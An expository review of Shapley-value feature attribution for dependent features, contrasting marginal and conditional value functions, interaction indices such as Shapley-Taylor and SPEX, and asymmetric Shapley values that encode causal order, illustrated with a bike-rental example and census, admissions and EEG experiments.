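# Learned feature interactions versus known causal structure in explanations of model predictions

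## How a prediction is divided among features that depend on each other

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. Analysts use these scores in fields like medicine, fraud detection and credit scoring, where the models that predict best are often too complicated to read directly. The scores are easiest to interpret when the features vary independently, but in most data they don't. For example, a model might predict bike rentals from season and temperature, which are related because winter days tend to be cold. If it predicts few rentals for a day in January, there is more than one reasonable way to divide the shortfall between season and temperature.

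Researchers disagree about what an analyst has to know before dividing a prediction among dependent features. Some methods need causal knowledge from the user. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user state that some features come causally before others, which changes how credit is divided. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, point out that such methods require knowing the causal relationships beforehand. Their own method computes Bivariate Shapley values and needs no causal graph. It learns from the model and the data how much one feature still matters to the output once another is known. These interactions are asymmetric because the result can change when the two features swap places, and the researchers distinguish them from causal dependencies. Both groups regard causal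 knowledge as scarce. Frye and colleagues think a full causal model is exceedingly rare in machine learning, where data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features, so their method accepts partial knowledge.

### The Shapley value

Both families use the same setup. A black-box model is a function f that turns a list of feature values x = (x1, …, xn) into an output f(x). An analyst can run it on any input without seeing its inner workings. To score the features, the analyst calculates the model's expected output when only a set S of them is known. This set is called a coalition, a term from game theory, and the expected output is the value function v(S). v(S) equals the average prediction when no features are known and f(x) when all of them are.

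In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, carry the rule over to models by treating each feature as a player and the model's output as the winnings to be shared. The features join the coalition one at a time. Each receives the change in v at the moment it joins, and since that change can depend on which features are already there, the rule averages it over all n! possible orders of joining:

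φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders π of ( v(Pre(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pre(i, π)) )

Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of feature i, and Pre(i, π) is the set of features that come before i in the order π. Many papers print a different-looking formula, a sum over coalitions S in which each term has the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. The two are equal, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show by counting. The members of S can come first in |S|! arrangements, then comes i, and the remaining features can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements, so exactly that many orders have S in front of i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

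φ(1) = ½ · (v(1) − v(none)) + ½ · (v(1,2) − v(2))

and the same with 1 and 2 exchanged. With twenty features there are already more than a million coalitions, and practical software samples orders or coalitions instead of going through them all.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction.
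- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Nullity: a feature that never changes v, whichever features joined before it, gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: two features that always change v by the same amount get the same score.

Asymmetric Shapley values drop the last of these axioms and keep the other three. All four axioms constrain the scores for a given v, but they don't determine which v to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, the choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

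### Two ways to fill in the unknown features

A model like the bike-rental one needs a temperature as well as a season to make a prediction, so defining v(S) requires a rule for filling in the values of features outside S.

The conditional value function averages over cases that agree with the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here X is a random case from the data, and the subscript S picks out the features in the coalition. If the analyst knows only that the day falls in midwinter, this function averages the model's output over midwinter temperatures. The marginal value function pays no attention to the known values when it fills in the rest:

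v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

It combines the known midwinter with temperatures from the whole year, including July. The two functions agree when all features are independent. Otherwise, they generally lead to different Shapley values.

The marginal version came into wide use as an approximation. Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is meant to estimate the conditional expectation. But the conditional distribution of the unknown features is seldom available, so the method assumes the features are independent, as Aas and colleagues describe. It takes rows from the training data, overwrites the features in S with their values in the case being explained, runs the model on each altered row and averages the outputs. This takes little compute and needs no model of how the features relate. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*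 (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for decision-tree models, use the marginal value function by default.

The overwriting can produce impossible cases. In an example from census data given by Frye and colleagues, the known feature is the marital status "never married", and the other features come from another person's row, which may list the relationship "husband". The model then has to predict the income of a never-married husband. Nothing in its training data constrained that prediction, but it is included in the average with the rest.

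How much this distorts an explanation depends on the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on synthetic data where the correct explanation was known. Each case had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden variable that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five largest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest, while conditional values failed far less often. The intermediate outputs showed that marginal values failed because they mix rows with different hidden values, which creates artificial outliers that the model then detects. The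 experiment is extreme because only a broken correlation makes a case an outlier, so error rates this high need not carry over to ordinary data.

Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible inputs, but they require estimating the distribution of the missing features given the known ones for every coalition. Aas and colleagues estimated these distributions from the training data, for instance by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with large pretrained models for tables.

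Conditional attributions can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores, and better estimation cannot prevent this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider two binary features that always have equal values, 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, and a model that returns the first. When both features are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, leaving a difference of ½ to divide between them. The marginal value function gives all of it to the first feature, while the conditional one gives ¼ to each. This does not violate nullity, because nullity is a condition on v, and knowing the second feature changes v by revealing the first.

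### Causal graphs and interventions

Both value functions need only the model and the distribution of the data, and neither contains information about what causes what. Methods that add this information use a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes such a graph as a picture of the data-generating process, meaning how the variables came to take the values in the data. Most graphs in this field are acyclic, which means that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

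Larger graphs consist of a few small patterns. In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third, as in season → temperature → bike rentals. Season and rentals are associated, but if season affects rentals only through temperature, the association disappears among days with the same temperature.

In a fork, one variable affects two others, as in temperature ← season → hotel occupation. Warm days and full hotels coincide although neither causes the other, and the association disappears among days in the same season. The common cause is a confounder of the other two variables, and it does the most harm when it is missing from the data. For example, obesity and sleep apnea may occur together because of a shared genetic predisposition, which an analyst with records of only the two conditions cannot hold fixed.

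A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed creates an association between them even when they are otherwise independent. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their simplified formula, diabetes raises the reading by 40 and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4, so 100 units of carbohydrate have the same effect as the disease. Breakfast size and diabetes are independent, but among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a lot are less likely to be diabetic, since their breakfast already explains the reading. Holding an effect of the collider fixed can also create such an association, as *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* notes.

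The graph also distinguishes observing a value from setting it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(X = x), represents an intervention that sets X to x and cuts it off from its usual causes, which in the graph means deleting every arrow that points into X. Suppose that season affects temperature. Someone who observes a freezing day learns that it is probably winter. If they could instead freeze the city by force, their best guess about the season would not change. But moving a day into winter would change its expected temperature as much as learning that it is a winter day, because no arrow points into season.

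Many papers call the marginal value function "interventional", which causes confusion. Janzing and colleagues justify the term by treating an intervention as setting the model's input numbers, as distinct from the weather or the person those numbers describe. Such an intervention changes an entry in a table but not the real season or temperature.

### Season and temperature, worked out

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses season, temperature and bike rental for an example small enough to compute by hand. Here, numbers replace the paper's symbols. Let X1 be the season, low in winter and high in summer, and X2 the temperature, both on scales with mean 0. The expected temperature for a given season is E[X2 | x1] = 0.8 · x1. The model f(x1, x2) = 100 · x2 predicts the number of rentals above or below the average. Season is an input to the model, but its weight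 is zero.

The day to explain has x1 = −1 and x2 = −0.5. It is a winter day, colder than the yearly average but milder than the −0.8 that one would expect for the season. The model predicts 50 rentals fewer than average, and the task is to divide those −50 between the two features. The value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Season | −80 | 0 |
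| Temperature | −50 | −50 |
| Season and temperature | −50 | −50 |

The two value functions differ only in the row where the season alone is known. Conditioning on the season gives an expected temperature of −0.8 and hence an expected output of −80. The marginal value function fills in temperatures from the whole year, which average 0, so knowing the season doesn't change the expected output.

Season adds 0 whether it joins first or second, and temperature adds −50 either way, so their marginal Shapley values are 0 and −50. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that in a linear model, each feature's marginal Shapley value is the feature's weight times its value's distance from the mean.

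For the conditional values, the order in which features are added matters. If season is added first, it receives −80, and temperature then receives +30 because the day is milder than average for the season. If temperature is added first, it receives −50, and season receives 0 because temperature already determines the output. Averaging the two orders gives −40 for season and −10 for temperature.

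If β is the model's weight on temperature and α is the 0.8, the conditional value function moves ½ · β · α · x1 from temperature to season, which is half of what one would predict from the season alone. *RelShap* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a linear model in which the first feature determines the second exactly. Respecting the dependence also moves half of the second feature's marginal score to the first in that case.

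Both answers have merits. Heskes and colleagues find the marginal one counterintuitive because it gives the same explanation for a fall day and an equally cold winter day, although that temperature is low for fall and high for winter. In the example above, a second day with the same temperature of −0.5 but in a warmer season, x1 = 0.5, also gets the marginal scores (0, −50). Its conditional scores are +20 for season and −70 for temperature, which reflects how unusual the cold is for that time of year.

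However, the conditional scores for the winter day assign −40 of the −50 to a feature that the model multiplies by zero. They also don't depend on season being a cause of temperature. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce the same data: the first feature causes the second, the second causes the first, each affects the other, or a hidden confounder affects both. The conditional Shapley values are identical in all four, and so are the marginal ones, so a reader cannot tell from either set of scores alone whether winter made the day cold.

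Both pairs add up to −50, and each satisfies the four axioms for its own value function. The choice between (0, −50) and (−40, −10) as the right explanation of the winter day therefore depends on what the explanation is for, and perhaps on causal knowledge that the calculation doesn't include.

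## Dependence, interaction and causation are three different relations

The sentence "season affects temperature in the bike-rental model" has at least three readings. It can refer to statistical dependence in the data, where winter days tend to be cold, so knowing the season changes what temperature to expect. It can refer to interaction in the model, where an extra degree of warmth might raise the predicted rentals more in summer than in winter. It can also refer to causation in the world, where moving a day from winter to summer would make it warmer.

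Dependence is a property of the features' joint distribution, whatever the model, while interaction is a property of the model's function f. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) call a model additive if it is a sum of functions of single features, like g1(x1) + g2(x2), and call any function that cannot be written this way an interaction. Causation concerns what would happen under an intervention, which in general neither f nor the data distribution determines.

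Researchers often blur these terms. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) defines feature interactions as "the contextual dependence between features" that jointly affect a prediction. Masoomi and colleagues also call their directed scores interactions, although a main use of these scores is to find redundant features, and redundancy can come from dependence alone.

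Simple examples show how the three relations differ. The XOR function of two independent coin flips, coded 0 and 1, returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither flip causes the other, but the model has an interaction, since changing the first flip from 0 to 1 raises the output if the second is 0 and lowers it if the second is 1. The bike-rental model f(x1, x2) = 100 · x2 has no interaction, even though season and temperature are strongly dependent and season causes temperature. Adding a term like 50 · x1 · x2 would create an interaction without changing how season and temperature are related. Temperature and hotel occupation are dependent because they share season as a confounder, but neither causes the other.

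| Features | Model | Dependence | Interaction | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coin flips | XOR | no | yes | no |
| Season, temperature | 100 · temperature | yes | no | yes |
| Temperature, hotel occupation | a weighted sum of the two | yes | no | no |

A cause and its effect are usually statistically dependent, but there are exceptions. If a drug raises blood pressure through one mechanism and lowers it by the same amount through another, dose and blood pressure can be independent even though the drug acts on both mechanisms.

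### The discrete derivative

Most methods for measuring an interaction within a single prediction start from the value function v. For two features i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, they compute

Δij v(S) = v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)

where S+i means S with i added. This is the discrete derivative, a counterpart of the second derivative in calculus. It equals what the pair adds to S jointly, minus what each feature adds to S alone. It is zero when, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, point out, adding j has the same effect whether or not i has already joined.

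For XOR, suppose the flips are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The expected output is ½ if we know neither flip, and still ½ if we know only one, because the other is equally likely to match or differ. The discrete derivative is therefore 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½. Each flip's Shapley value is ½ · 0 + ½ · ½ = ¼, which doesn't show that knowing one flip changes the expected output only when the other is also known.

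Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, interpret a positive discrete derivative as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. But in XOR, when both flips are 1, the output is 0 and the discrete derivative is 0 − ½ − ½ + ½ = −½, even though neither flip can replace the other. The sign is negative only because the output is below average. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that a user cannot tell from a negative Shapley-based interaction score whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off.

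The result also depends on which value function goes in. On the winter day from the running example, the marginal value function gives

−50 − 0 − (−50) + 0 = 0

and the conditional one gives

−50 − (−80) − (−50) + 0 = +80.

Both lines use the same model. With the marginal value function, an additive model always has a discrete derivative of zero, because each known feature contributes its own amount regardless of which other features are known. The conditional value function also reflects dependence between features. Season and temperature both indicate the same cold, and the +80 corrects for counting it twice. The positive number indicates redundancy here because the separate effects are negative.

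Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same pattern of signs in a random forest predicting house prices. Where the predicted price was below average, the single-feature effects were negative and most of the influential pairs had positive scores. They suspect correlated features are the reason. But they replaced each absent feature with its average, which ignores correlation, so correlation could have produced the pattern only through what the forest had learned.

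Dependence and interaction can cancel each other out. König and colleagues show this with a value function v that measures predictive power, the share of the outcome's variance that the features in S explain across the whole data set. They compare two data sets in which Y = X1 + X2 + c · X1 · X2 and both features are normally distributed with variance 1. The first has c = 0 and independent features, and the second has c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5. In both, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. The discrete derivative is therefore zero in both, and no method that uses only v could distinguish them.

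König and colleagues separate the two effects by fitting the best additive approximation to the model and treating the remainder as pure interaction. The variance of this remainder is the contribution of interaction, and a second term, computed from the additive part, is the contribution of dependence. For the data set with c = √6, their formula gives +2.7 for interaction and −2.7 for dependence, out of a total variance of 10.5. The method requires the additive fit as extra information. It describes predictive power over a population, so it does not directly explain the forecast for one winter day.

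### From the discrete derivative to an index

With more than two features, Δij v(S) can differ from one coalition to the next, and an index has to average it. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens put on an axiomatic basis in 1999, does this by treating i and j as one player. That leaves n − 1 players, who can join in (n − 1)! orders. Counting the orders in which exactly S precedes the fused pair, as for the Shapley value, gives

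I(i,j) = Σ over S without i and j of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δij v(S)

With two features, S can only be the empty set, so the index for XOR is the ½ calculated above. Dhamdhere and colleagues cite a recursive axiom that describes the same index as feature i's Shapley value in a game where j is always present minus i's Shapley value in a game where j is absent.

The index lacks the efficiency property of Shapley values. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the single-feature Shapley values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so the pair scores would have to sum to zero to keep the total equal to that gap, and in general they don't. In the XOR case the gap is ½, but the two Shapley values of ¼ and the pair score of ½ add up to 1. One remedy is to subtract half of each pair score from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair, which in the XOR case leaves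 each flip with a separate effect of 0.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley-Taylor index to restore efficiency directly. In its pairwise version, a single feature gets only v(i) − v(none), the change it makes when it joins first. For a pair, the index puts all n features in a random order, takes the set that precedes both i and j, and averages the discrete derivative at that set over all orders:

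T(i,j) = (2/n) · Σ over S without i and j of Δij v(S) / C(n − 1, |S|)

where C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| items from n − 1. For XOR the single scores are 0 and the pair gets ½, which adds up correctly.

The two indices agree on pairs as long as the value function contains no interaction among three or more features. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare them on a function of three features that are each either present (1) or absent (0):

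F = x1 + x2 + x3 + c · x1 · x2 · x3

Suppose c = 12. With all three features present, F is 15, of which 12 comes from the three-way term. The Shapley-Taylor index assigns 4 to each of the three pairs and 1 to each feature. The Shapley interaction index assigns 6 to each pair, for a total of 18. After the subtraction, each feature is left with −1, although its own term in the function is +1.

A majority vote among three features shows a different weakness. If the third feature votes no, both features in a pair must vote yes to change the result, and Δ is 1. If the third feature votes yes, either feature in the pair is enough, and Δ is −1. The Shapley interaction index averages these values to zero for every pair, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair ⅓. However, the Shapley-Taylor pair scores also include every interaction among three or more features, so a large score for two features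 may reflect an interaction among a larger group.

### Why such an index has no direction

The recursive description sounds directional, because it measures how j's presence changes the contribution of i. Exchanging the two roles gives the same number:

[v(S+i+j) − v(S+j)] − [v(S+i) − v(S)] = v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)

[v(S+i+j) − v(S+i)] − [v(S+j) − v(S)] = v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)

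The first line is the effect of j on i's contribution, and the second is the effect of i on j's. They are equal for every S, so their weighted averages are also equal when the weights depend only on S. This holds for both indices above and for every v. Similarly, *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) expresses the Shapley interaction index as an integral of a mixed partial derivative, and the order of differentiation does not matter for smooth functions.

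In *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) define a score for the contribution of one word given the presence of another, and they draw it as a graph with different weights in the two directions. For single words, their formula is a sum of discrete derivatives with weights that depend only on the size of the set, so the exact scores in both directions must be equal. The differences in their graphs can come only from the random sampling they used to estimate the score or from code that departs from the formula.

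Their experiments don't contradict this, because a method can rank words well without any information about direction. Deleting the 20% of words that the best version of their method ranked highest lowered a language model's confidence in its classification of film reviews by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.09 for the Shapley interaction index.

The interaction score also remains symmetric when v includes causal knowledge. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) computes the Shapley interaction index for a value function that sets the known features by intervention. In the running example, if season causes temperature, setting the season to winter lowers the expected output by 80, and the discrete derivative is +80. If temperature caused season instead, setting the season would leave the temperature unchanged, and the discrete derivative would be 0. The score depends on the causal direction,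 but it is still one number for the pair.

### How many features symmetric methods can handle

An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ coalitions. The Python library shapiq computes 18 interaction indices and related quantities exactly, and Muschalik and colleagues published exact values for 2,042 test cases so that others can check their approximations. For cases with up to 16 features, they stored v for every coalition, which takes up to 65,536 evaluations per case. A paragraph of text has hundreds of words, and checking every group of up to d words takes on the order of nᵈ steps.

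*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) scales to about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter to a language model's output. It masks some of the words, runs the model on the rest, and treats the output as a function of the mask. A Fourier transform rewrites this function as a sum with one term for each set of words. A term changes sign when any one word in its set is masked or unmasked, and its coefficient measures how much that set matters.

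SPEX chooses masks that sum the coefficients into a limited number of groups. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurements with shifted masks. Each shift flips the sign of that large coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words are in the coefficient's set. Because the shifts come from an error-correcting code, the pattern of signs identifies the set even when small coefficients add noise.

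Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, some with more than a thousand words, and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering data sets. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random masks per text. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score only single features. In one of the data sets, people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than the other interaction indices, and in a text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three marked sentences. The method can fail when the output is not dominated by a small number of interactions.

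SPEX also needs many runs of the model, roughly 20,000 for 100 inputs and interactions of up to five, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that strong interactions tend to come with strong interactions among their subsets: when they removed one member from a top-ranked set, the smaller set was also top-ranked more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees learn this nested structure well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on masked inputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees. On film reviews and captioned images, it matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. The texts in its main tests had 256 to 512 words or 64 to 128 sentences. The trees did worse in simulations where the interactions weren't nested.

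ProxySPEX can also treat a model's internal components as features. One example is attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. Butler and colleagues switched off heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its accuracy on history questions. The model stayed more accurate when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep than when they used a linear method or took the best of 5,000 random selections.

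Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also train trees as a stand-in for the model, but compute the interaction indices from them with a much faster exact formula. They can then estimate the remaining error from the difference between the trees and the real model. Across 54 data sets of tables, text, images and graphs, their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than both ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method that was previously the most accurate when many model evaluations were allowed. ProxySHAP also worked with more than 1,000 features. The error correction helps mainly below 30 features, because its noise grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions. Many of the tabular tests explain models that are themselves boosted trees, which may favor a tree-based stand-in, but ProxySHAP kept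 its advantage on neural networks.

SPEX and ProxySPEX replace masked words with a fixed placeholder, so dependence between words cannot affect the value function v the way it affects the conditional value function. They would therefore find no interactions in an additive model. All these methods assign a single number to an unordered set of features, so scaling them up does not reveal causal direction.

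### What an asymmetric score could measure

In the conditional values for the winter day, each feature's contribution is 80 higher when it is added second than when it is added first, as the symmetry requires. But temperature adds +30 after season, while season adds 0 after temperature. A score built from the amounts each feature adds second can be asymmetric, and so could indicate a direction.

Such a score can measure how much the temperature still changes the expected output once the season is known. If one feature never changes the expected output once another is known, whatever else is known, it is redundant given that other feature. In the example, the season is redundant given the temperature, but not the reverse. Bivariate Shapley values average these further changes.

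An asymmetric score could also follow the causal direction, but the analyst can't determine that direction from the remaining amounts. They come from the conditional value function, which is the same whichever feature causes the other, so the analyst has to supply the direction or infer it from data under further assumptions. Imposing an order can also give unequal scores to features that the model treats alike. On XOR, if the same flip always joined first, it would get 0 and the other would get ½.

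## Using a known causal order: asymmetric Shapley values

An analyst who knows that season affects temperature, and not the reverse, can use this knowledge by letting season join the coalition first. Frye and colleagues built asymmetric Shapley values (ASVs) on this idea. They object to the symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for features that carry the same information about the output. For example, two binary features that always have equal values each get half of the credit. If the first feature fully determines the second, an analyst might want to give the first all of the credit, but the symmetry axiom doesn't allow this.

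Frye and colleagues therefore drop symmetry and let the analyst put a weight w(π) on each order of joining:

φ(i) = Σ over all orders π of w(π) · ( v(Pre(i, π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pre(i, π)) )

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If every order has weight 1/n!, the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value. The other three axioms hold for any weights. Efficiency holds because the changes within a single order add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction, so a weighted average over orders adds up to the same gap. Game theorists had already studied such scores under the names "random-order values" and "quasivalues".

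Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function throughout because they think causal knowledge is useless until the correlations between features are modeled correctly. With the marginal value function, the scores in the running example are the same in either order, so changing the weights on the orders has no effect. The same is true of every additive model.

### Causes first or effects first

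The weights can encode causal knowledge in two opposite ways. The distal choice gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their direct and indirect effects, and zero weight to all other orders. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds once its causes are in the coalition. The proximate choice puts effects before their causes, so a cause gets credit only for what its effects leave unexplained.

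For the winter day, with x1 = −1 for season, x2 = −0.5 for temperature and a prediction of 50 rentals below average, the scores are:

| Orders used | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with equal weight | −40 | −10 |
| Season first (distal) | −80 | +30 |
| Temperature first (proximate) | 0 | −50 |

The distal choice gives temperature a positive score even though the day is colder than the yearly average. Season joins first and is assigned the whole shortfall expected on such a winter day, 80 rentals. The model predicts a shortfall of only 50, which leaves +30 for temperature. Temperature is now compared with what is normal for the season, and the day is mild for winter.

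A day with the same temperature in a warmer season, x1 = 0.5, gets +40 for season and −90 for temperature. The temperature is the same on both days but its scores have opposite signs, so a reader who doesn't know which order the analyst used could easily misread either explanation.

Heskes and colleagues compared two days using a model trained on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. ASVs that placed the date before the weather in the causal order attributed them mostly to the time of year. Heskes and colleagues think this puts too much weight on the time of year and prefer their own causal Shapley values, which credit both it and temperature.

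### One known relation is enough

The analyst can use partial causal knowledge instead of a full causal graph. Knowing only that feature i comes before feature j excludes exactly half of all orders, since swapping i and j turns each allowed order into a forbidden one. The formula then averages over the other half. It uses a single order if the complete ordering is known, and all orders if there is no causal knowledge, in which case the scores are ordinary conditional Shapley values.

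Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) rely on a single relation of this kind in a medical application, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*. They predict relapse-free survival for 845 patients with colorectal cancer from gene data, tumor stage, and background variables such as age and gender. Researchers often judge the importance of genes by how much they improve a model that already contains the clinical variables, and the improvement is often disappointingly small. But genes may affect survival through the state of the disease, in which case the tumor stage already contains part of their effect.

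Van de Wiel and colleagues assume that genes (G) come before disease state (D) and leave the position of the background variables (C) open. If we treat each group as one feature, three of the six orders remain: GDC, GCD and CGD. Disease state joins after genes alone in one of them and after both other groups in two, so its score is

φ(D) = ⅓ · (v(G,D) − v(G)) + ⅔ · (v(G,C,D) − v(G,C))

Genes join first in two of the three orders, so two thirds of their score comes from what they predict on their own. In a simulation with four variables, genes accounted for half as much of the explained variance as disease state under symmetric scoring and twice as much under asymmetric scoring. The data and model were the same, so the fourfold change in the ratio comes from the assumed order.

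### Experiments on income, admissions and brain signals

Frye and colleagues tested ASVs on three kinds of data. They averaged the scores for single predictions over a whole data set, which divides the model's accuracy among the features. Accuracy here means the probability that a label drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities is correct. When one group of features always joins before the rest, its scores add up to the accuracy the model gains from those features alone.

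The first experiment used census data. A neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year with 85% accuracy, compared with 76% for always predicting the larger class. Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education, marital status and occupation. They assumed no order within either group, which left one in 495 of the possible feature orders.

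Sex had a relatively small score under ordinary conditional Shapley values but the largest ASV, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. According to Frye and colleagues, sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and weekly working hours well enough to be a strong predictor of income by itself. Symmetric scoring splits the credit between sex and those later features. The 3 points measure predictive accuracy, not how much a person's income would change if their sex were different, and they don't show that the network uses the sex input directly.

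The second experiment reversed the order to test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues generated two sets of college admissions data with gender, test score and department as features. In both sets, 80% of women and 20% of men applied to the more competitive department. In the fair version, admission depended only on test score and department, yet 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted. In the unfair version, admission also depended on referrals, which the data didn't record. Two thirds of men and one third of women received referrals. The admission rates were almost the same as in the fair version, at 64% for men and 36% for women.

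Frye and colleagues treat department as a resolving variable, one through which gender may legitimately influence admission. They add department before gender, so the score for gender measures only what it contributes once the department is known. This score was practically zero for the network trained on the fair data and clearly above zero for the one trained on the unfair data, which could only use gender as a stand-in for the missing referrals. Ordinary Shapley values for gender are generally nonzero in both cases, so they can't tell the two networks apart. The test depends on a moral judgment the analyst must make beforehand. If women had been steered away from the less competitive department, treating department as a resolving variable would hide the unfairness.

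The third experiment used time as the causal order. A recurrent neural network classified one-second electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps, as seizure or no seizure with 98.3% accuracy. The ASV calculation added each time step only after all earlier ones. The ASVs fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten over the whole second.

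The later steps therefore add little once the first 25 are known, though they are no less informative in themselves, since each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a seizure that usually lasts at least 30 seconds. Reversing the order would probably concentrate the scores in the last steps. The ASVs also differ from the ordinary Shapley values in more than the ordering, because Frye and colleagues computed the ordinary values here with the marginal value function and the ASVs with the conditional one.

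Frye and colleagues also checked the ASVs by training a separate network for each step on only the data up to that step. The accuracy of these networks closely followed the running total of the ASVs, so an analyst could estimate, without retraining the model, how much accuracy would be lost with a shorter recording. This is good evidence that ASVs measure what each feature adds to prediction in a given order. None of the three experiments tests whether the order is causally right, because they knew or assumed the order each time.

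### What an order cannot express

Heskes and colleagues object that ASVs can change abruptly when the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. Their example is XOR with two independent inputs. When the output is 1, each input scores ¼. If the analyst states that the first input comes before the second, the first scores 0 and the second ½, although the first has no effect on the second.

To study weak links, Heskes and colleagues made the two inputs agree more often than chance, by an amount ε between 0 and 1. When both inputs are 0, the ordinary conditional scores are −¼ · (1 − ε) each. With the first input placed first, they are 0 and −½ · (1 − ε). As ε shrinks to zero, the asymmetric scores approach 0 and −½, not the −¼ each that an analyst without a stated order would report. Heskes and colleagues confirmed this jump with neural networks, training 100 networks at each link strength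 on 100 data points each. With so little data, an analyst could hardly tell a weak link from an absent one, yet the explanation depends heavily on which one the analyst assumes.

Frye and colleagues hold the user responsible for the order. They warn that a wrong order would cancel the method's benefits, advise having a domain expert check it, and see this burden as a tradeoff for flexibility. In the running example, an analyst who wrongly believed that temperature causes season would report 0 and −50 instead of −80 and +30. Later experiments with corrupted graphs measure how much such errors matter. But making the user responsible doesn't settle the XOR case, where the stated order may be correct even though the first coin tossed doesn't affect the second.

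A better defense is that the scores 0 and ½ correctly describe how the prediction develops over time. The expected output is still ½ after the first toss, and the second toss determines the output. Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric scores may be preferable when the temporal order is clear. The scores are misleading only if read as measuring how much the model relies on each coin, since XOR depends on both equally.

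The formula also allows weights between the extremes. For example, giving the first order a weight of ¾ would produce scores of ⅛ and ⅜ on XOR. In their experiments, though, Frye and colleagues either allow an order fully or exclude it, and they do not use causal strength to set the weights.

Some causal knowledge can't be expressed as an order. Obesity and sleep apnea may each make the other worse, or a shared genetic predisposition may cause both. Neither comes first in either case, so the analyst has to keep both orders, and the ASVs equal the ordinary conditional Shapley values. If a model predicts hours of sleep using only apnea, obesity still gets half of the change in expected output that comes from knowing obesity alone. This makes some sense if losing weight would reduce the apnea. Heskes and colleagues call it unrealistic if genes cause both, because losing weight would then leave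 the apnea unchanged. ASVs give the analyst no way to specify the shared genetic cause, whereas causal Shapley values can take it into account.

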